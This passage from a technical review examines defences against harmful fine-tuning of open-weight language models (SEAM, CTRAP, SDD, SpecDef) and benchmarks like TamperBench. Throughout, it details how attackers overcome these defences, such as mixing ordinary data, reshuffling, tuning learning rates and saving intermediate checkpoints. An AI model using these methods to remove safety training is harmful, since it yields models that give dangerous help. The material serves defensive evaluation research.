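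The fourth-power law describes harmless fine-tuning. An attacker who trains on harmful examples will usually start with a gradient that points into the sensitive directions, so the drift grows in proportion to $t$ and the safety loss in proportion to $t^2$. Early in training, this is faster than the fourth-power law, and the drift does not require curvature.

The theory is still a serious problem for defences that identify dangerous directions once, at release, and rely on them staying the same. But developers cannot use it to predict how long a model will remain safe, because a lower bound on damage sets no limit on how fast an attack can succeed.

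## SEAM, SDD and CTRAP: making harmful training destroy usefulness

Some attacks on RepNoise and TAR failed because the attacked model lost its general ability. This was largely a side effect of those defences, but it is the goal of SEAM, CTRAP and SDD. They accept that an attacker can lower the harmful loss, and try to make the loss on general capabilities rise as the harmful loss falls, so that the attacker never has a model that is both harmful and useful. The idea goes back to MLAC, though MLAC tried to block a single task and the newer methods try to wreck the whole model.

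### Gradients that oppose each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, build the conflict into the gradients with a method called SEAM. Let $g_h$ be the gradient of the harmful loss and $g_c$ the gradient of the capability loss. A small attack step of size $\eta$ changes the capability loss as follows:

$$L_c(\theta - \eta g_h) \approx L_c(\theta) - \eta \, g_h \cdot g_c.$$

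If the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, the product $g_h \cdot g_c$ is negative and the capability loss rises. SEAM therefore adds the cosine of the angle between them to its training loss:

$$\cos(g_h, g_c) = \frac{g_h \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_h \rVert \, \lVert g_c \rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and $-1$ when they are exactly opposed. SEAM trains the model to lower this cosine, using 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary instructions.

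Two more terms complete the loss. One raises the harmful loss at release, so that an attack needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Differentiating the cosine with respect to the weights would require Hessians, so SEAM estimates the derivative by recomputing both gradients at slightly shifted weights. The only theorem in Wang and colleagues' paper bounds the error of that estimate and does not cover what happens during an attack.

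### A way around the conflict

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows why opposed gradients at release are not enough. Let its losses be

$$L_h = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 1)^2, \qquad L_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(x(1 - y) + 0.2\big)^2.$$

The developer releases the model at $(0, 0)$, where the harmful loss is 0.5 and the capability loss is only 0.02. The gradients there are $(-1, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0)$, which point in opposite directions, so SEAM's cosine is at its minimum of $-1$.

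An attacker who trains only on the harmful loss, with a step size of 0.5, lowers that loss to 0.125 in one step, but the capability loss rises to 0.245. With further training, the capability loss approaches 0.72, and the attacker ends up with a harmful but broken model, as the developer intended.

Now suppose the attacker trains on the sum of the two losses. The first step again raises the capability loss, this time to 0.18. But once $x$ has moved, the capability gradient also has a component along $y$, and raising $y$ reduces the damage from moving $x$. After ten steps the harmful loss is about 0.001 and the capability loss is about 0.004, which is lower than at release. The cosine between the two gradients is slightly above zero after nine steps, so they no longer oppose each other.

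In this example, no small step from the released weights lowers both losses. That is true only because the opposition is exact. If the cosine is $c$, a step of length proportional to $\eta$ against the sum of the two gradients, each scaled to length 1, changes the harmful loss by about

$$-\eta \, \lVert g_h \rVert \, (1 + c),$$

and the capability loss by the same expression with $g_c$ in place of $g_h$. Unless $c$ is exactly $-1$ or a gradient is zero, both losses fall at once. Wang and colleagues compared harmful and ordinary gradients from several parts of the SEAM model and found them more than 90 degrees apart in a two-dimensional projection. This fits the intended mechanism, but it leaves room for such steps, and it describes only the released weights.

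### SEAM under attack

Wang and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by training it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates. Harmfulness is the average score, from 0 to 100, that a classifier gives the model's answers. General ability is average accuracy on four standard tests. Each figure is an average of 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, undefended | Ability, SEAM |
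|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

These are strong results, and SEAM lowered the model's ability by less than one point before any attack. Only the two highest learning rates destroyed the model, which then wrote strings of disconnected words. At the lower rates it kept much of its ability and didn't become harmful, so SEAM combines self-destruction with ordinary resistance. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks left general ability largely intact, which is good evidence that this term causes the collapse.

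The tests are more demanding when the attacker also trains on ordinary data. In one, 20 per cent of the training examples were harmful and the rest were general instructions. The undefended model's harmfulness score reached 76.6, while the SEAM model's reached 9.5. The SEAM model's ability score was 50.9 before the attack and 50.8 after it. Wang and colleagues describe a loss of ability that grows with the share of harmful data, but their figures show none. With no collapse in ability, only resistance to the training kept the model from becoming harmful.

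In another test, the attacker trained on harmful data and added a loss term for ordinary instructions. As the weight on that term rose from 0 to 0.2, harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and ability from 42.7 to 44.6. Both changes are small but favour the attacker, as in the two-weight example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to preserve a model's abilities need further study.

They count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its ability exceeds 30. Both attacks with ordinary data stayed just below the harmfulness threshold, but three others crossed it:

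| Model and attack | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B, learning rate 0.0001 | 17.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, learning rate 0.00005 | 12.6 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B, categories of harm left out of SEAM's training | 11.7 | 49.7 |

These are modest successes for the attacker, since the undefended versions scored 77.4, 78.0 and 27.1 for harmfulness. They are still exceptions under the developers' own rule, and Wang and colleagues present all three sets of tests as evidence of robustness.

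A collapsed SEAM model is also hard to repair. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples brought its ability to 25.8 at best, about half the original level. But an attacker can start again from the released weights and loses only one training run.

### A trap one step away

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, train the collapse directly. Their method simulates one harmful step, as Booster does, but Booster tries to make that step achieve little, whereas CTRAP tries to make it ruin the model. In simplified form, it minimises

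$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_h(\theta)\big).$$

The first term trains the released model on refusals and helpful answers. The second, the collapse loss, measures how poorly the model predicts one fixed token, such as the word "error", at every position in ordinary dialogue after the simulated step. A model with a low collapse loss outputs that token whatever the prompt.

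Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services and attacked it using LoRA, with 20 passes over the data. On Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, 500 harmful examples raised the harmful score to 65.5 with ordinary safety training and 11.3 with CTRAP. When they mixed harmful examples into film reviews, making up a quarter of the data, the score was 28.4 with ordinary safety training and 3.3 with CTRAP. Booster scored slightly lower than CTRAP on average in the mixed attacks on Llama 2. CTRAP's results also depend on its settings. In one test, raising the simulated step size from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 2.2 to 10.8.

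Yi and colleagues report harmful scores for models attacked with a mix of harmful and ordinary data, but they measured task accuracy only for models fine-tuned on purely harmless data. So the main results do not show whether mixed-data attacks produce a broken model or a working one with a low harmful score. Yi and colleagues did find that the collapse develops more slowly on mixed data than on purely harmful data.

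As with TAR, the objective covers only the simulated attack, so it does not constrain the paths an attacker takes by mixing ordinary examples into the harmful training data.

### Fluent answers to the wrong question

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind VAA) pairs about 8,000 harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. A request for advice on bullying, for example, might get a short biography of a novelist. A similarity check removes pairs in which the answer happens to be relevant. The model then learns the remaining pairs through ordinary fine-tuning, without a simulated attack or a comparison of gradients.

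The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely and the model's previous answers less likely. If those previous answers were high-quality general text, the model should get worse at producing such text. But a language model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so training can make a biography less likely after a question about bullying without making it less likely after a request for a biography.

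Chen and colleagues prove that there are settings in which harmful training lowers general accuracy, but not that every attack does so. Their proof replaces the language model with a simple classifier and treats the attacked model as a weighted average of the original and an almost ideal harmful one.

The experiments are more encouraging. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. Without SDD, the share of answers with the highest harm rating reached 50, 80 and 80 per cent respectively. With SDD, it stayed at zero. On the version of Llama 2 without chat training, the share was between 15 and 21 per cent with SDD and between 43 and 57 per cent without it.

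Harmful training also lowered the SDD chat model's accuracy on MMLU from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent, not far above guessing, while harmless training raised it to 49.1. None of the attacks mixed harmful data with ordinary data, which could directly restore the good answers that harmful training is supposed to damage.

### Harm and ability on the same checkpoint

Chen and colleagues report harmfulness and general ability in separate tables and do not state that the figures describe the same attacked model. An attacker needs one set of weights that is both harmful and useful. If one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) is harmless and capable and a later one is harmful and broken, the attack has not yet succeeded. If the two measurements come from different runs, they cannot show whether any single model has both properties.

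A harmfulness score can also mislead by itself. After one attack on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with SEAM, the model was of little use because its ability score had fallen to 25.7, but its harmfulness score of 52.5 would by itself suggest that the defence had clearly failed. A harmfulness score of zero may come from a model that refuses or from one that writes gibberish.

Measuring harmfulness and ability only at the end of training is still not enough, because an attacker can save a copy of the model at any step. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Wang and colleagues found a harmfulness of 9.9 and an ability of 39.2 after a run of 12,500 steps, and 0.0 and 25.7 after a run of 50,000 steps. The longer run ended in collapse, but it may have passed through a model that met both of the attacker's conditions. Zloczower and colleagues therefore measured both properties throughout their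 attacks, and found that longer training made CTRAP and SDD models more harmful in every run.

### The trade-off a proof would need

For self-destruction to amount to a guarantee, the conflict between the two losses has to hold throughout the reachable set. With $\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ again the thresholds for harmful and capability loss, one way to prove this would be to find a positive weight $\mu$ and a number $m$ such that

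$$L_c(\theta) + \mu L_h(\theta) \ge m > \kappa + \mu \epsilon$$

for every model in that set. A harmful and useful model would make the sum at most $\kappa + \mu\epsilon$, so none could exist there. In the two-weight example this fails, because both losses are zero at $(1, 1.2)$ and an attacker can get as close to that point as needed.

For a real model, the condition cannot hold over all possible weights. The undefended Llama 2 model, which has the same architecture as the SEAM model, became harmful and kept its ability after 250 steps of the same attack. The resulting harmful model is probably also close to the SEAM model. SEAM's training took 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, and the attack took 250 steps at 0.00005. If each step changes a weight by about the learning rate, the two models differ by roughly 0.02 at most in any weight. A proof would therefore have to show that no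 attack in the family can find such a model within the budget, even though one is probably nearby. SEAM's opposed gradients, CTRAP's single simulated step and SDD's existence theorem do not establish this.

Such a proof would still cover only attacks that train the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a self-destructive model gave substantially more harmful answers after tampering that involved no training.

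## Six defences under longer fine-tuning, and other common tests

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their defence against, and the defence can pass because of test details that seemed unimportant at the time. Qi and colleagues looked for such details in the tests of RepNoise and TAR. They took the developers' published models, kept mostly to the kinds of attack the defences were claimed to resist, and varied the tests slightly.

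### Small changes to the tests

RepNoise's developers had presented the attack data in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues used the same code and settings but shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates in the original tests, the most harmful of the five attacked models scored almost as high as an undefended one. Without shuffling, they reproduced the original results, so RepNoise's developers had reported their figures correctly. TAR also did worse with shuffled data. Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio only to about 45 per cent. With shuffling, the most successful of five attack runs passed 60 per cent for all three attacks.

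If one shuffled run in five breaks a defence, a developer who tries the attack once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' training code with a widely used public library, and the attacks on both defences succeeded more reliably. With a different learning-rate schedule, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed largely restored the model's accuracy every time. They traced the difference to the first few training steps, when the TAR model's gradients are extremely large and the resulting jumps in the weights seem to break the model. The new schedule avoided those jumps. If this explanation is right, much of TAR's resistance comes from this early instability, and an attacker who avoids it meets little resistance afterwards.

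One weakness appeared without any attack. An early TAR model scored close to 25 per cent on WMDP-Bio in the standard question format, which suggested it had lost the knowledge. It scored above 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's ordinary chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers pick out its answers. A later TAR model did not have this problem, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

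The retest also provides evidence on whether the two methods remove knowledge. Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated data should not restore knowledge that a model has really lost. Yet training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio after training on data covering knowledge that its developers wanted it to keep. The TAR result is less convincing because the developers later found hazardous text in that supposedly harmless data, so the model may have relearned some hazardous knowledge from it.

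### Fifteen defences and four templates

The retest covered two defences, and others might be sturdier. Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen for a shared weakness and sorted them into two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to keep the harmful loss high when an attacker trains to lower it. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, aim mainly at self-destruction.

They also sort the methods into four templates by how the training loss represents a future attacker. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, that rewards refusals and general ability.

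| Template | What the defence adds | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded disturbance | Good behaviour under the worst disturbance in a limited set | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Less usable structure in activations on harmful text | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | A chosen property of the model after a rehearsed attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
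| Coupling | A link between harmful progress and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD |

T-Vaccine applies Vaccine's disturbance to selected layers only, Antibody resembles Booster, and KT-IPA combines two templates. The simulated-attack template is the most flexible. Its loss has the form

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'),$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated attack and $R$ penalises whatever the developer does not want to find there. If $R$ penalises harmful answers, the result is an anchoring defence such as TAR. If it penalises general ability, the result is a self-destruction defence such as CTRAP.

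The templates overlap. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under bounded disturbances but also describe it as a simulated attack. Both descriptions fit, because AntiDote trains a model against add-ons that a second network generates.

All four templates assume a limited attacker, but nothing enforces those limits after the weights are released. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predict that the defences will weaken as an attacker keeps training.

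### Three passes over 9,000 harmful examples

They tested six defences (Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The attack used LoRA to train on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, with no ordinary data mixed in. It passed over the examples three times, which took 3,375 steps. Each defended model faced the attack at three learning rates, making 72 runs, and the undefended models went through the same attacks for comparison.

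Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints in each run, closely spaced at the start and further apart later. At each checkpoint they measured harmfulness and ability, both of which an attacker wants. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the model's answers to 1,000 unseen harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how useful they were. They measured ability as average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard tests.

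In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so using any of the six defences made almost no difference.

The count of 72 out of 72 includes very small rises, so it is less informative than it looks. A model that goes from 0.02 to 0.04 is more harmful but still of little use to an attacker. The comparison with undefended models is better evidence, and the Llama 3.1 results are nearly conclusive for that model at that learning rate.

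In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, after about as much training as in the undefended model. So in many cases the attacker did not need an unusually long attack. Zloczower and colleagues describe most of the defences as delaying the attack, but the delay was probably short.

### Where the defences held up

Four runs at the highest learning rate show how much the outcome varied:

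| Model and defence | Harmfulness at the end | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on the Vaccine model clearly succeeded, as harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and the model's scores on the ability tests improved. CTRAP should have made the Zephyr model collapse, but the model became highly harmful and lost only about an eighth of its ability score. Whether this second attack succeeded depends on how capable a model must be to count as useful.

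With VAA on Qwen3, by contrast, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, and by the end the model's ability was close to chance. VAA is an anchoring defence, so its developers had not intended this collapse, but an attacker gains little from such a model. An attacker who saved copies during fine-tuning could return to an earlier, more harmful one, which may have kept more of its ability.

VAA on Zephyr is the strongest counterexample to the general pattern. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every checkpoint and learning rate. However, VAA also removed more than half of the model's ability above chance. Before any attack, the undefended Zephyr model scored 0.664 for ability and the VAA version 0.425, on tests where guessing would score at least about 0.25. A developer would be very unlikely to release such a model in place of the original. The result still shows that an attack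 of this length can fail, though Zloczower and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the model would withstand a longer one.

The experiment has other limits. Every run used the same random seed, dataset and training objective. The attacker repeated the same 9,000 examples instead of using new ones. The early checkpoints came from runs with a schedule set for all three passes, so they do not show how little training a quick attack would need. Fan and colleagues designed sharpness-aware unlearning to remove biological knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to prevent harmful answers, so its results here may not reflect how well it removes that knowledge.

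Using a single seed weakens the comparisons between defences more than it weakens the main finding. Another seed might change which of two defences looks better, but an attack that has already produced a harmful and useful model would still count as a success. More seeds could only give the attacker more chances against the defences that held.

A larger gap is that none of the six defences works by removing information. The evidence on RepNoise has to come from elsewhere.

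### The same defences at five learning rates

In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues compared ten earlier defences with their own method, SpecDef. They took published models that other teams had trained to lose biological knowledge and fine-tuned all the weights on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio. Each run lasted at most 510 steps, and they used five learning rates with three seeds each. They stopped a run early if accuracy on 255 unseen questions passed 60 per cent, or if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled.

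The table gives the average number of steps and the final accuracy at three of the five rates.

| Model, with accuracy before the attack | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (48%) | 93 steps, 61% | 30 steps, 65% | 20 steps, 63% |
| RepNoise (33%) | 510 steps, 47% | 40 steps, 63% | 30 steps, 63% |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning (28%) | 510 steps, 46% | 73 steps, 61% | 43 steps, 63% |
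| TAR (29%) | 510 steps, 31% | 126 steps, 61% | 66 steps, 64% |

At the lowest rate, TAR's accuracy had barely moved after 510 steps, while the undefended model passed 60 per cent in 93. At ten times that rate, TAR passed 60 per cent in about 66 steps, or roughly 400 training examples. Perplexity did not double in any of the runs in the table, so these attacks did not succeed by wrecking the model.

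At the two higher rates, attacking TAR still took three to four times as many steps as attacking the undefended model, though part of that difference may come from TAR's lower starting point. A slowdown of this size would hardly matter to an attacker who can finish in 66 steps. TAR's apparent strength at the lowest rate matters even less, since the attacker chooses the rate.

The 60 per cent threshold is higher than the undefended model's accuracy before training, so some of the improvement must be new learning from the training questions rather than the return of lost knowledge. This makes it harder to tell what the defences removed, but the attacker benefits from both kinds of improvement.

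RepNoise showed the same pattern against harmful fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues trained it on harmful questions and answers for 2,597 steps at the lowest learning rate, and a classifier still marked only about 10 per cent of its answers as harmful. The undefended model had passed 60 per cent in 293 steps. At five times that learning rate, RepNoise passed 60 per cent after 216 steps, and at thirty times, after 63. A developer could truthfully report from the first result that RepNoise withstands more than 2,500 steps of harmful fine-tuning, but this would be badly misleading because it describes only one learning rate.

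### TamperBench

Most of these experiments vary one thing at a time, but a real attacker can tune everything together. Casper and colleagues note that little infrastructure exists for testing models under tampering. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a shared set of tests, to fill that gap, and used it to test 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama 3 with published defences, including TAR.

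The tests cover nine kinds of tampering. Two are harmless fine-tuning, with and without LoRA, which can weaken safety by accident. Six are types of harmful fine-tuning, such as training in other languages or jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the harmful training examples. The last disturbs the model's internal representations while it answers, without changing the weights. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues used an automatic search to try 40 combinations of settings. They then kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10 per cent.

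For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of them and averaged 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when it trained all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, so an attacker who knew nothing about jailbreak-tuning would have been almost as effective.

Differences between models were small as well. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Smaller models scored lower because their harmful answers were less detailed and convincing, not because they refused more often. In a preliminary test, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, so its greater size did not protect it.

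Among the published defences, TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. After malicious attacks, it refused an average of 38 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model. But even before an attack, the TAR model scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format. When a language model graded the answers by their content, TAR's score rose to 24 per cent, still far below the undefended model's.

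Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. On two of the models, Booster, SDD and two others left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. On the two Llama models, T-Vaccine and a data-curation method called CTRL reduced MMLU-Pro scores to between 7 and 9 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten options.

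The limit of 10 per cent is measured against the defended model's own score, so an attacked TAR model with 17 per cent on MMLU-Pro would count as having kept its ability, although few attackers would want it. A high harmfulness score in these tests therefore establishes that the attacker obtained a useful model when the defence had preserved ability, but not for TAR, T-Vaccine or CTRL, which had already damaged the model.

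Some of the defences worked against the much weaker attacks their developers had in mind. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps with 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned Booster against it, Booster cut Qwen3's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and TAR in this comparison. A fine-tuning service that limits its customers' training and screens their data might benefit from such a defence.

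In February 2026, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) named Triplet as a leading defence. But in the later version, where Triplet is called CRL, it averages 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model, and helps only against harmless fine-tuning.

### A score for the whole attack

A table of worst cases does not show how long a model held out. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that does. At intervals of 100 steps during a 500-step attack, they multiply a model's safety by its capability. Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this product over the attack:

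$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t) \, dt.$$

They report it on a scale with a maximum of 1. Multiplying at each step before adding is sensible, because a model gets no credit for being safe at one time and capable at another.

Eleven models scored between about 0.15 and 0.36. TAR came last, below small models with no special defence. Its safety averaged 0.917, but its capability only 0.144. Both figures suggest that it was no longer answering properly. Guessing on WMDP-Bio would give a safety of 0.75, so the rest of TAR's safety score came from doing worse than chance. This agrees with TamperBench, where the TAR model also did poorly and failed to give a letter in 22 per cent of its answers.

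The integral is less suited to ranking models by what they deny an attacker. A model that answers 60 per cent of the hazardous questions and 80 per cent of the general ones scores

$$0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32,$$

about the same as the best defended model in the comparison. Yet that model is both knowledgeable about the hazard and capable, which is what the attacker wants. A broken model scores poorly even though the attacker has no use for it. An average can also hide a single dangerous checkpoint. For a developer who wants a model that remains both safe and useful after careless fine-tuning, the integral is informative. For a determined attacker, the relevant figure is the best checkpoint in the run.

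### One success and many failures

The claim that a safeguard blocks every nearby path is false if a single attack from the stated family, within the budget, produces a checkpoint that is both harmful and useful. The run against Vaccine on Llama 2 is such an attack if the family and budget allow ordinary LoRA training for 3,375 steps and the threshold for harm is below the run's final score of 0.393. In that case, no further experiment can make the claim true for that model, and the developer can only weaken it by narrowing the family, shortening the budget or raising the threshold.

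A failed attack is weaker evidence for a defence than a successful attack is against it. In the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, TAR withstood all three runs at the lowest learning rate. Thirty more attacks with different seeds at that rate might also have failed and made a developer very confident, even though an attack succeeded at a learning rate five times higher. VAA's record on Zephyr consists of three runs with one dataset and one objective. That is a good reason to try other attacks on the model, but not yet to believe they would fail.

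Tests can support narrower claims. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings given to safes, where the label TL-15 means that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The label doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks, but buyers still find it useful. It works partly because a slightly different drill should take about as long as the one tested. But for RepNoise and TAR, reshuffling the data was enough to turn a failed attack into a successful one. A comparable rating for model weights would therefore require testers to search hard among the permitted tools for the most damaging combination and report that result instead of the average.

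## SpecDef: a proof of slowed training and a proof of its limit

A proof, unlike a test, could cover attacks that nobody has tried. In their February 2026 work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues look for such a proof in optimisation theory, which studies how many steps training needs. Convergence-rate control, as they call the general strategy, changes the released weights so that harmful fine-tuning takes more steps. They say that no earlier defence against harmful fine-tuning came with a theoretical guarantee. They prove theorems that link their own method, SpecDef (short for Spectral Deformation), to slow training, but they also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it with moderate effort.

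### Curvature and the size of a step

Suppose a loss depends on one weight $w$ and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}Lw^2$, where $L$ is the curvature. (In this section, $L$ without a subscript is always a curvature and $L_h$ is the harmful loss.) The gradient is $Lw$, so one training step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into

$$(1 - \eta L)\,w.$$

With $\eta = 1/L$, the weight reaches the minimum at zero in one step. With a learning rate between $1/L$ and $2/L$, it overshoots but lands closer to zero with each step. Above $2/L$, it lands further away each time, so training diverges.

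In a model with many weights, $L$ is an upper limit on the curvature in every direction. The most sharply curved direction limits the safe learning rate for all the weights, again to about $1/L$, which can make training very slow. If the curvature is a million in one direction and 1 in another, a learning rate of one millionth is safe for the first, but covering half the distance to the minimum in the second takes about 693,000 steps.

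Rosati and colleagues rely on two classical results. Let $D$ be the distance from the released weights to a solution. For plain gradient descent, a gradient no longer than $\epsilon$ takes

$$k \ge \frac{(L D)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. For Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds momentum, bringing a convex (bowl-shaped) loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum takes

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2 L D^2}{\epsilon}} - 1.$$

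With $L = 2$, $D = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the accelerated formula gives 19 steps. Multiplying $L$ by a million raises this to 19,999, about a thousand times as many. In the first formula, the same change multiplies the number of steps by a trillion.

Lu and colleagues found that harmful models can lie close to the released weights, so increasing $D$ looks unpromising. Another idea is to release the model at a bad local minimum, where the harmful loss is high but every small move raises it. Rosati and colleagues reject this because such points seem to be rare in large networks and finding them is computationally intractable. Noise in training can also move a model out of such a minimum, which leaves curvature as the remaining option.

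### Raising the curvature without changing the outputs

The curvature of a whole network is hard to compute, let alone control. Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer can control it through a single weight matrix. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. Write $\sigma_1$ for the largest. If part of the Hessian of the loss is a product $AWC$, where $W$ is one of the network's weight matrices, then

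$$\sigma_1(\text{Hessian}) \;\ge\; \sigma_{r_1}(A)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_{r_2}(C)\,\cos\phi_1 \cos\phi_2$$

for any choice of the ranks $r_1$ and $r_2$. $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the rest of the network, and the cosines measure how well the directions that one matrix stretches line up with those of the next. In words, the largest curvature grows at least in proportion to the largest singular value of $W$, unless the matrices are so badly aligned that a cosine is zero.

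A chain of three weights with output $abcx$ shows where this comes from. The second derivative of the output with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $bx$. If the developer multiplies $b$ by 1,000, this part of the curvature grows by the same factor.

SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and adds a layer next to each matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. Enlarging the matrices alone would ruin the model, but the added layers keep its outputs the same, so the change is a reparameterisation. The main experiments enlarged 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The method requires no training and took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters.

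SpecDef's effect on an attack depends on the size of $\alpha$. Take a model whose output is $ab$, where the released model outputs 1 and an output of 2 is harmful. SpecDef would replace $a = b = 1$ with $a = \alpha$ and $b = 1/\alpha$. Suppose the learning rate is one millionth and the attacker's optimiser moves each weight by that amount at every step, as AdamW roughly does.

| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Attack on the toy model |
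|---|---|
| 1 | About 400,000 steps |
| 1,000 | About 1,000 steps |
| 1 million | 1 step |
| 100 million | The first step takes the output from 1 to 101, and it never settles at 2 |

So a moderate multiplier speeds up this attack, and a large one makes every step overshoot. The attacker could respond with a lower learning rate. SpecDef assumes that updates become numerically ineffective below some minimum rate, and Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at rates below about one millionth. They therefore suggest starting with a multiplier of about a million, the reciprocal of that rate, and adjusting it by experiment. If the minimum comes from rounding, it depends partly on how precisely the attacker's software stores the weights, which the defender does not control.

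### Divergence at large multipliers

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In one test the attacker tried to restore biological knowledge that an unlearning method had removed, and in the other the attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers. As before, each run stopped when the score passed 60 per cent or perplexity doubled. The researchers count doubled perplexity as divergence, and therefore as a success for the defence. The table shows averages over three runs at the lowest learning rate, one millionth.

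| Multiplier | Relearning biology | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 steps, 62% | 293 steps, 62% |
| 1,000 | 176 steps, 42%, some runs diverged | 33 steps, 67%, some runs diverged |
| 10,000 | 13 steps, 20%, all diverged | 13 steps, 62%, some runs diverged |
| 1 million | 10 steps, 22%, all diverged | 10 steps, 4%, all diverged |

At a multiplier of 1 million, every run diverged at all five learning rates in both tests. No earlier defence in the comparison withstood the same sweep of learning rates.

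SpecDef did worse in the middle rows, where the multiplier was 10,000. At four of the five learning rates, at least one harmful fine-tuning run did not diverge. Under the stopping rule, those runs must have passed 60 per cent, and they did so within about 20 steps, while the undefended model needed between 63 and 293 steps at the same rates. When SpecDef failed, it made the attack faster than having no defence. Rosati and colleagues expected some acceleration with optimisers like AdamW and say that small multipliers are not meant to provide resistance. But a developer who set the multiplier too low would release a model that is easier to corrupt than an undefended one.

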